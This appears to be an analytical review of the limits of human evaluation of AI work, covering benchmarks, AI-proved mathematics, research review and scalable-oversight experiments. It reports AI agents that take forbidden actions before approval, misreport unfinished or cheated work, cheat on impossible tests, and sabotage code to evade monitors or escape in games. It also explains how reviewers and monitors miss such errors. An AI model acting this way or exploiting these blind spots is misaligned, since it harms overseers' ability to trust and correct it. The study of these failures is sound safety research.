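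In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director and must handle a show displaced by a network broadcast. It may not offer the affected advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, followed this rule in one of three attempts. In the other two it offered the slot too early, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. A reviewer who saw only the final schedule would have missed the early offers.

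On a single attempt, the best model passed every check in 68.2% of tasks. Professionals working alone on some of the same tasks met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of the working days. Those figures understate what people can do, because the participants were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. Even so, the results show that reviewers don't need to outperform an agent to judge it.

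Two human reviewers who graded runs separately agreed on 90.4% of check verdicts, with a kappa of 0.61. After discussion, they agreed on every check in 150 runs. An AI judge using the same checks gave the same overall verdict as the reviewers on 94.7% of these runs. In all eight exceptions, the judge passed a run that the reviewers had failed.

The checks make judging the work much easier than doing it. The agent has to realise, during a busy day, that the offer needs approval. The reviewer already knows this and only has to find out whether approval came first. When Barres and colleagues took the checks away and asked five AI models whether the agent had handled the day well, four approved 62 to 78% of the runs the judge had failed. They never mentioned the problem in about half of the lapses they let through, and in another 39% they described the forbidden act and called it right. The study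 didn't test people without the checks, so people's false approval rate might be higher or lower.

Writing good checks took a lot of expert work. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and researchers accepted 100 after revising each for at least two weeks. Reviewers then examined the tasks, and professionals tried some of them. A developer can justify this effort for work that recurs, such as handling refunds, but rarely for a task an agent will do once. The checks also cover only the mistakes someone anticipated. Reviewers and the AI judge agreed least on whether the agent had kept information confidential, matching on 81.7% of those verdicts compared with 93.6% of the others.

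People can therefore still judge a model's work after it surpasses them at the task, if they know what good conduct looks like and can find the relevant facts. So "the model outperforms our experts" is a poor way for a safety plan to define the point where human evaluation stops working. The same result doesn't show that people can judge tasks for which nobody could write the checks.

### When reviewers have too much to read

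Shlegeris's concern about volume and delay applies to agents that write code. If agents raise a team's output from 50 changes a week to 500 and its total review time stays at 50 hours, reviewers have six minutes for each change instead of an hour.

People adapt to this pressure by taking shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed.

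Fatigue may pass after a break, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that heavy use of AI also erodes the skills that reviewers need. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A developer who no longer writes the code understands it less well, and someone who learns a job with an agent may never gain the skill to check the agent's work. If the company also trains its next model on these reviewers' approvals, their mistakes become part of the training signal.

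This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people's own reports and from other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly reviewers of AI agents get worse. But if reviewers do get worse, $f$ could rise while the AI system stays the same, which complicates any statement about the limit of human evaluation. A developer should repeat known-answer tests even when it hasn't changed the model, and compare people who only review with people who still do the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular work that keeps their skills in use.

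### When the agent's summary misleads

A reviewer who can't read the whole record will usually start with the agent's own summary, which can be misleading. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, often with many agents working for long periods without supervision. He reports that the agents skipped the harder parts of a task, claimed to have finished, and either left out the problems or mentioned them where a reader could easily overlook them. He also reports that on very difficult tasks they often cheated without making this clear.

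The problems were worst on work that a program couldn't easily check. Greenblatt often thought a project was going well and learned only later how little the agents had achieved. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked good to graders who couldn't check it properly.

Asking another AI to review the work helped in simple cases. In harder ones, the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that specific kind of cheating. The reviewers' opinion of a run could be a surprisingly poor guide to its real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated looked better despite achieving less.

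In the coverage example, the reviewer chose steps at random. If a summary instead leads them to a polished 10% of the steps that contains only 2% of the errors, their chance of catching an isolated error falls from 8% to 1.6%. Reviewers should choose some of the steps before they read the summary. They can also ask the agent whether it followed all of its instructions, since Greenblatt found that the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't. Asking takes almost no effort, but it works only while models answer honestly.

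Greenblatt's account reflects one person's experience with models that companies have since replaced, and he deliberately gave them work near the limit of their ability. He estimated a 70% chance that within a year, models would show much less of the behaviour he described on tasks equally hard for them. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. If he is right, the visible cases will become rarer first, and a developer who counts complaints about overselling could mistake the decline for a complete solution.

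### Signs that review is falling behind

A developer can track the share of the work that people read. Review software can record which steps someone opened and for how long, though people can open a step without reading it. Reviewers who open 30% of all steps might open only 5% of those that changed data or sent messages, so the developer should count these more important steps separately. The developer should also keep a separate count of steps that only an AI has read.

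Review time per task is easy to record but harder to interpret. If the average stays at 20 minutes while the typical record grows from 200 steps to 2,000, reviewers have gone from reading ten steps a minute to a hundred, and they are almost certainly skimming. Review time may fall for a good reason, such as a better display of what the agent changed. Planting known errors in some records shows whether reviewers are skimming, because $f$ will rise if they are.

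Errors found late are the most direct evidence, because each one is a mistake that reviewers approved. The developer can count the errors that users, tests or later reviews uncover within 90 days of approval, and divide by all the errors found in the same work, including those that reviewers caught. Without a fixed period, recent approvals will look better than older ones because people have had less time to find the errors in them.

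This figure can look good simply because few of the missed errors have surfaced. Suppose a batch of work contains 100 isolated errors and reviewers catch eight. If 12 more surface within 90 days, 60% of the known errors were found late, which should cause alarm. If only two surface, the late share is 20%, although reviewers missed the same 92 errors. To estimate how many errors remain hidden, the developer can pick a few approved records at random and pay someone to read every step. If each record would take weeks to read, this may be possible only a few times a year.

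## Judging research-level outputs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a long piece of work, so a developer doesn't have to pay someone to do it. Few other fields have a check this strong. Mathematics therefore gives a good idea of what people still have to judge when every step is correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

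OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Together these make up about 2% of the release, counting only errors found in the first four days.

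OpenAI said it had produced computer-checkable versions of the main results in 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had such a version.

Human checking has been much slower. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, tried to read the paper and found that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the paper's central claims, Astra had to piece them together from all over the text. The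 Verge, as summarised by Signal Desk, expects mathematicians to need years to make sense of the whole release.

An attempted proof can attract experts' attention and still be wrong. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Ten years later Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to contain a fallacy. An AI system has now proved the conjecture, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

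### What a proof checker settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians most often use for this. Someone writes the theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

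Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most research. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 working days to read that proof, but nobody has to, because Lean checks every line equally well.

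But the check covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might carelessly formalize it as $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n \geq 3$. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

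That mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

A Lean expert can usually spot such mistakes when the statement is short, but some theorems have very long statements. One is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the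 best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This makes some sense, because a wrong definition would probably have left one of the groups off the list, making the theorem false and unprovable.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Future theorems will build on shared definitions, and an error in one could carry over into every statement that uses it.

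The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. If the other 252 statements all match, the code proves the main result of about 35% of the manuscripts.

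Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. The author saw no reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail any of the tests he recommends, but five weeks after the release nobody had run those tests systematically.

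The false approval rate $f$ for checking whether the proof establishes the formal statement is close to zero, however long the proof is. People have to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper, and $f$ for that judgment probably rises with the number of definitions they have to read.

A proof checker can't show whether a result matters either. One of the October papers gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The old method takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and the new one replaces $\log n$ with roughly $(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. For a billion numbers, that change alone would save less than a trillionth of the work. The result matters to theorists because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results but expected uses to follow once people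 understood the ideas. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

### When the reference answers are wrong

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so tests of research-level work often depend on answers that people have worked out. If an expert makes a mistake in a long calculation, a model that gets it right will lose marks.

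Wrong reference answers do more damage as models improve. Suppose 6% of the reference answers are wrong, and correct answers to those questions get marked wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, only about 8% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it is right 98% of the time, about 75% of them are, so training on those marks would mostly penalise correct answers.

People can still settle many of these cases by redoing the disputed step. A developer should have someone do this whenever a strong model disagrees with the reference answer, and should also recheck a sample of the answers where the two agree, in case both contain the same mistake.

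### A dispute about novelty

A correct result may not be new. In a hypothetical case, AI agents search DNA databases and report an enzyme system that no published work describes. A laboratory then says it had already found the same system but hadn't published it.

Both sides could agree that the enzyme system exists. A reviewer could confirm every DNA sequence and still not know whether another laboratory had found the system first, because a literature search wouldn't show the earlier finding. How much of the discovery was the AI's depends on how people steered its work, and a reviewer can't tell that from the result. This matters for a safety plan if a developer uses discoveries to judge how much research its models can do without human guidance.

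### How errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues consider research meant to show that an AI system is safe. In their scenario, AI agents and people study the next generation of agents together and produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

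A developer can't safely give a new system the chance to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what these imply about the system's behaviour in situations where it could do such harm. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a hard-to-supervise task.

Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. In an invented example, a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%.

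Agents may also make errors that human researchers wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name. This error would be easy to fix, but a model could also pick up subtler clues that reviewers wouldn't know to look for.

Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. With some invented numbers, it is possible to see how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is one half before anyone reads the papers, and a favourable result is certain if the model isn't scheming. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each study. If the theory is wrong, which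 has probability $q$, a scheming model passes them all. After $n$ favourable papers, the probability of scheming is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)2^{-n}}{1 + q + (1-q)2^{-n}}$$

If the theory is certainly right ($q=0$), ten papers reduce the probability to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, ten papers reduce the probability only to 9.2%, and more papers of the same kind can't bring it below 9.1%. In that case, a reviewer who treats the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if every paper they approved was good. Known-answer tests on individual papers wouldn't reveal this mistake.

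Agents could make the problem worse by producing more papers than anyone can compare, all written by models with the same training. They might eventually use concepts that people can't understand, in which case even unlimited time wouldn't help a reviewer. In many sciences, later experiments correct the mistakes that reviewers miss, but in AI safety research an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

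### Which steps rest on data

Most of this argument is reasoning, and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Models misreport or cheat on hard work | Measurements on current models |
| Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Reasoning, with some support from the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues |
| AI errors look unfamiliar | Reasoning and a hypothetical example |
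| AI research shares hidden errors | Reasoning; Shi and colleagues found correlated results from two companies' models |
| People can't evaluate some arguments | Reasoning about future systems |
| Corrections come too late | Reasoning about how developers release systems |

When given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Evaluators could count these cases because they knew that no honest solution existed. The figures show that models sometimes misreport their work on hard tasks, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors in ordinary research. Nobody has directly tested the central prediction that safety research done by AI would contain more hidden errors after review than comparable human research.

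The Unique Games proof gives some support to the idea that AI arguments will look strange. Moshkovitz wrote that much of the paper was unclear and didn't make sense, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". The proof is correct, but without a proof checker, an expert might reasonably have rejected it. Unfamiliar arguments may therefore lower the true approval rate, $s$, as well as raise $f$.

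### Why Leike is more hopeful

Jan Leike, whose scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks Bowkis and colleagues adopt, gave a more hopeful account in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January 2026 while he worked on alignment at Anthropic. He argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model could then work on aligning a superintelligence. Researchers would be able to read and understand its work because it would be at a human level in their own field.

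Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the resulting record. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. Fairly simple changes to the training data reduced one class of misbehaviour by agents to almost zero. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

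He also thinks researchers can avoid many fuzzy judgments. Several areas of alignment research already have a score that agents can try to improve, and people could write and refine rubrics for others. If models have poor taste in what to study, they could try many ideas, and people or models could then select the most interesting results for models to replicate. He estimates that decisions based on taste take very little of his team's time. But he admits the team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025.

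A reader replying to the post objects that these judgments are made throughout the workflow. A model writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to report, so there is no separate piece of fuzzy work for a person to check. Replication may not help much either, because a model that repeats an experiment ten times with the same mistaken assumption may get the same wrong result each time.

The disagreement is about whether researchers who can read a piece of work can also judge it. The audits don't settle this, because they measure how models behave in test scenarios, not how many research errors people catch. Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the best-scoring models in Leike's account, but Greenblatt saw it and other models skip the hard parts of projects and claim to have finished. Both observations can be right, because an audit mainly finds the kinds of misbehaviour it is designed to provoke.

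Leike and Bowkis largely agree about what happens once people can no longer understand what models do. Leike compares improving a model at that stage to raising the score on a test that developers can't inspect and only partly trust. He hopes developers will have a trustworthy AI researcher before that point. His plan depends on people checking that researcher's work while they still can, so it becomes more important to know where that point is.

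### Expert review in social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether people could make AI-assisted research more reliable. Across 280 runs, AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a research question, analysed data and wrote a paper. The runs used four datasets, three on modern health and one a population register from Qing-dynasty China.

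The main experiment compared two arrangements, with 100 runs each. In one, the agents did everything, including writing the analysis code. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. The person approved the question and method before seeing the results, which made it harder to choose a method for the attractive answer it gave.

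Three experts then judged every run without knowing which arrangement had produced it. They asked whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could separate cause from coincidence, and whether the conclusions matched the results. The majority decided each verdict, and agreement between the experts averaged a kappa of 0.67. They found a critical failure in 72% of the runs without human review and 16% of the runs with it. The difference was largest for the Qing register, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%.

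Two features of the design complicate this apparently strong evidence for human review. First, a decision not to publish a flawed study counted as a success. That suits a test of whether bad work gets published, but it hides how much good work the system produced. The method failed the experts' standard in 35 of the 100 reviewed runs, so at most 65 could have produced a sound study, compared with 28 of the unreviewed runs.

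The same figures give a rough estimate of $f$. Of the reviewed runs, 17 had defects in feasibility, 35 in method and 22 in consistency. Some runs probably had more than one kind of defect, so between 35 and 74 were defective. Since 16 counted as failures, the reviewers let through between 22% and 46% of the defective runs. The results don't show how many sound studies the reviewers rejected, so $s$ remains unknown.

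The other complication is that human review was only one of two changes. Zhu and colleagues used the remaining 80 runs to separate them:

| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and results | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each cell contains only 20 runs. With the rows combined, human approval reduced failures from 21 in 40 to 13 in 40, a drop of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21. Fixed code reduced them from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40, a drop of 30 points with a similar margin. Human review probably helped, but the evidence for fixed code is stronger, despite the paper's title.

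One case suggests why the two may work well together. The agents tried to measure how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people, who were eligible, with urban people, who weren't. This works only if inflammation had been changing in the same way in both groups before the scheme began. A test in the fixed code showed that it hadn't. Early AI drafts understated the problem and treated it as repairable, but later rounds of AI review made it explicit, and the person in charge refused to publish. As with CriticGPT's comments on code, the reviewer had a specific flaw to examine.

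### Research tasks nearest the limit

Human evaluation is furthest from failing on proofs of short formal statements, because a stronger model can write a longer or stranger proof without making it any harder to check. It is closer to failing on theorems that need thousands of lines of new definitions, because people still have to confirm that those definitions mean what they should, and few people can.

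On well-defined calculations that no proof checker covers, a strong model may be right where an expert's solution is wrong. A developer therefore can't assume the expert is right when the two disagree. But people can still redo a disputed step, so this problem affects a single expert's quick marking more than careful checking.

Human evaluation is even closer to failing for claims about cause and effect drawn from existing data. If the reviewers in the social science experiment approved 90% of sound studies, their $s-f$ was between 0.44 and 0.68, so they may already have fallen below a standard of 0.5. They had automatic tests to help, and they were judging the output of a model that several newer ones have since surpassed. Where no such test exists, $f$ is likely to be higher.

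Judgments of novelty and importance are at least as uncertain, but a mistake usually only misplaces credit or wastes research time. Overall safety assessments are the most serious case, because reviewers have to combine related evidence about behaviour they can't observe directly, and a wrong approval could do great harm before anyone discovers it. Human judgment of current models' safety may already fall below a reasonable standard, but nobody can measure $f$ directly without knowing which assessments are wrong.

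Bowkis and colleagues suggest substituting completed research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. A developer could have the model draw conclusions from each project's early evidence, then ask evaluators to approve or reject those conclusions before learning how the project turned out. The share of wrong conclusions that evaluators approve would estimate $f$ for research judgment. This estimate might still be too low for safety assessments, since most completed projects have results that somebody could eventually check.

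## Forecasting the limit before it is reached

A known-answer test measures $f$ for existing models. To have better evaluation methods ready in time, a developer also needs to estimate $f$ for future models. Researchers disagree about how far off the limit is, and much of their disagreement is about whether judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

### Is judging work easier than producing it?

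Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that judging work is usually easier than doing it. He noted that football fans can tell who is winning without playing well themselves, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. If those judgments were worthless, he argued, companies that put less effort into them should be outcompeting those that put in more.

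He also cites the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. That is only modest agreement after allowing for chance. It suggests that reviewers can learn something about a paper in 12 hours, but not that they can tell whether it is right.

Leike gives some exceptions himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Most buyers can't test a nutritional supplement, and low-quality products often flood that market. He also expects that work designed to deceive will be harder to judge. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they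 can't run it to test it, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth published a more abstract counterexample the same month, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. He thinks people believe checking is easier because they look at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as equations and passwords.

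A commenter replied that this doesn't matter much for delegation. A reviewer can send back a program if it isn't obvious that it stops. That policy keeps $f$ low but rejects good work that is hard to follow, so $s$ falls. If a model's best work becomes too strange to check, $s-f$ can still drop below the standard even if reviewers approve nothing bad.

The discussion then turned to software security, where writing a secure program can be easier than confirming that someone else's is secure, because an attacker needs only one hidden flaw while a reviewer has to check everywhere. The same commenter answered that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise an attack when shown where it was. CriticGPT relied on the same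 principle. Another reader objected that a developer needs to know that no flaws remain before releasing a system, and that this is much harder to confirm than a single flaw.

Whether an output is easier to judge than to produce depends on what the evaluator has to judge. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but little time to check that it works. That quick check wouldn't reveal whether the site leaks passwords.

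When human evaluation stops working also depends on whether anything is pushing the outputs to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects to Leike's plan to have AI do alignment research because selecting the proposals that look most promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Football fans have an easier task because the players' score doesn't depend on the fans' impressions.

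### Why it matters where the limit lies

Even if Leike is right about most tasks, human evaluation will eventually fail on many of them, because models improve much faster than people do. The dispute is therefore about how far work can exceed people's own ability before they can no longer judge it. On CoworkerBench, reviewers with a list of checks could judge work that was far better than their own, but reviewers may misjudge work with hidden security flaws even when it is no better than theirs.

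Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF, comes largely from the question of whether solutions are generally easy to check. If they are, he explains, people can safely delegate work in general.

Whether the limit lies above or below human level matters a great deal for AI safety research. If people can still evaluate research done by a human-level AI, they can use it to help align a stronger successor. If their judgment fails earlier, they will rely on flawed research before AI is good enough to help them fix the problem.

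In a 2023 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leike said he did not know how people could align a system vastly smarter than themselves. He proposed to align only the next generation of models, use it to align the one after that, and repeat. He also noted that models' abilities are uneven, since GPT-4 spoke more languages than any person but was poor at arithmetic. People could therefore become unable to judge a model's work on one kind of safety research while still easily judging its work on another.

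Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks nobody has really tested this plan yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that overseeing current models is comparatively easy because people can read what a model did and decide whether it was bad. They can then use that correct answer to adjust the training until the problem goes away. They would have no such answer for a system whose actions are too complex for them to understand. Hubinger thought models at the time were still well within what people could understand by direct review.

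A reader who replied to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* was less worried, arguing that today's models are already capable and aligned enough to monitor the next generation. This is the same plan as Leike's, and it depends on people having judged today's models correctly.

Hubinger's description already fits some fields badly. Less than a year later, Dana Moshkovitz couldn't read the Unique Games proof without AI help, although a proof checker could confirm its steps. If poor grading caused the misbehaviour that Ryan Greenblatt described for Redwood Research, weak evaluation has also already affected training. However, the graders in that case may have been models rather than people.

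### Extrapolating the false approval rate

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew the problem as a graph, with task difficulty on one axis and AI progress on the other. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with it. He marked where he expected RLHF to start failing. Repeated known-answer tests would let a developer put numbers on such a graph.

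Suppose a developer has measured $f$ for four generations of a model, using the same kind of task, the same evaluators and the same time limit. Since $f$ can't go above 1, a straight line through the raw figures would eventually give impossible values. The developer can instead use the log-odds, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, which have no upper or lower bound. These figures are invented:

| Generation | $f$ | Log-odds | Rise |
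|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | |
| 2 | 0.16 | −1.66 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.37 | −0.53 | 0.57 |
| 5 (forecast) | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.555 |

The log-odds rise by an average of 0.555 per generation. Adding that to the latest value, −0.532, gives 0.023, and converting back gives the forecast:

$$f = \frac{e^{0.023}}{1+e^{0.023}} \approx 0.51$$

If $s$ stays at 0.9 and the standard is that $s-f$ must be at least 0.5, $f$ can't exceed 0.40. The log-odds of 0.40 are −0.405, so the line crosses the limit only 23% of the way from the fourth generation to the fifth. A plan would need to set its trigger well before that.

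If each measurement used 200 bad outputs, sampling error alone gives the forecast for the fifth generation a 95% range of about 0.40 to 0.61. The developer would make nearly the same decision anywhere in that range, because even the most favourable value barely meets the standard.

Generations are also a poor unit, since a company can call any improvement, large or small, a new generation. If the fifth model improved twice as much as its predecessors, the same line would predict an $f$ of 0.64. Plotting the log-odds against a capability score would avoid this problem, provided the score still distinguishes between the strongest models.

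A sudden change is a bigger problem. In one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, RLHF alone raised the log-odds of $f$ by 0.99, nearly twice the rise per generation in the invented series. A developer who changes how it trains models should therefore measure $f$ again before trusting an old trend. Extrapolation would also fail if the fourth model made mistakes that reviewers could find with a simple test and the fifth learned to avoid exactly those.

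### Using weak models as stand-ins for people

Models beyond the limit don't exist yet for a given task, but a developer can already have a weak model judge a strong one and see how judgment fails as the difference grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with up to 14 language models in four games. One model played the Guard, which tries to catch or stop its opponent, and another played the Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Each model got one score as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$. The team fitted these scores so that the Guard's chance of winning was as close as possible to

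$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess, and it gives a Guard whose score is 400 points lower about a 9% chance of winning. The log-odds that the Guard loses are $\frac{\ln 10}{400}(E_H - E_G)$. If both scores rise linearly with capability, so do these log-odds, as the invented series assumes. A rise of 0.555 in the log-odds per generation means the model gains about 96 points on its evaluators each time.

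Engels and colleagues expected straight lines only in the middle of the range. For a model with general capability $g$, they proposed that its score in a game follows

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play, so extra capability makes no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$ its score rises by $\alpha$ points for each point of capability. Above $g_2$ it already plays as well as anyone can. The paper calls this curve a "Double ReLU", after a function used in neural networks. The first test was a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The scores roughly followed the predicted shape, levelling off once models had found the best strategy.

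Extrapolating from the flat stretch at the start can fail without warning. Suppose four generations of models are too weak to hide their mistakes well, and $f$ stays at 0.10 throughout. A straight line fitted to those four points predicts 0.10 for the fifth generation. But if the fifth passes $g_1$ and gains 400 points on its evaluators, $f$ jumps to 0.53.

The four main games gave very different results:

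| Game | The Guard's task | How scores changed with capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Guard's rose, Houdini's stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players by discussion | Both rose, Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice deliberate sabotage in a program | Both rose, Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
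| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Guard's rose, Houdini's stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. If both sides are equally likely to be right, 51.7% corresponds to an $s-f$ of only about 0.03.

The Backdoor Code result is also easy to misread. To win, a Houdini had to write sabotage that passed the program's normal tests, produced a wrong result on a chosen input and escaped the Guard's notice. More capable models won more often because they wrote more sabotage that worked, while $f$ for working sabotage showed no clear increase. A developer using this kind of game should report how often sabotage works separately from how often working sabotage escapes notice.

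The gap in the last column is a difference in general capability, which the team measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The strongest model in the study scored 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that assume no model has reached a flat part of the curve.

They also assume a chain of overseers, much like Leike's plan. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, where both scores rise by one point for each point of capability, the chance that a chain of $n$ steps succeeds is

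$$P_n = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

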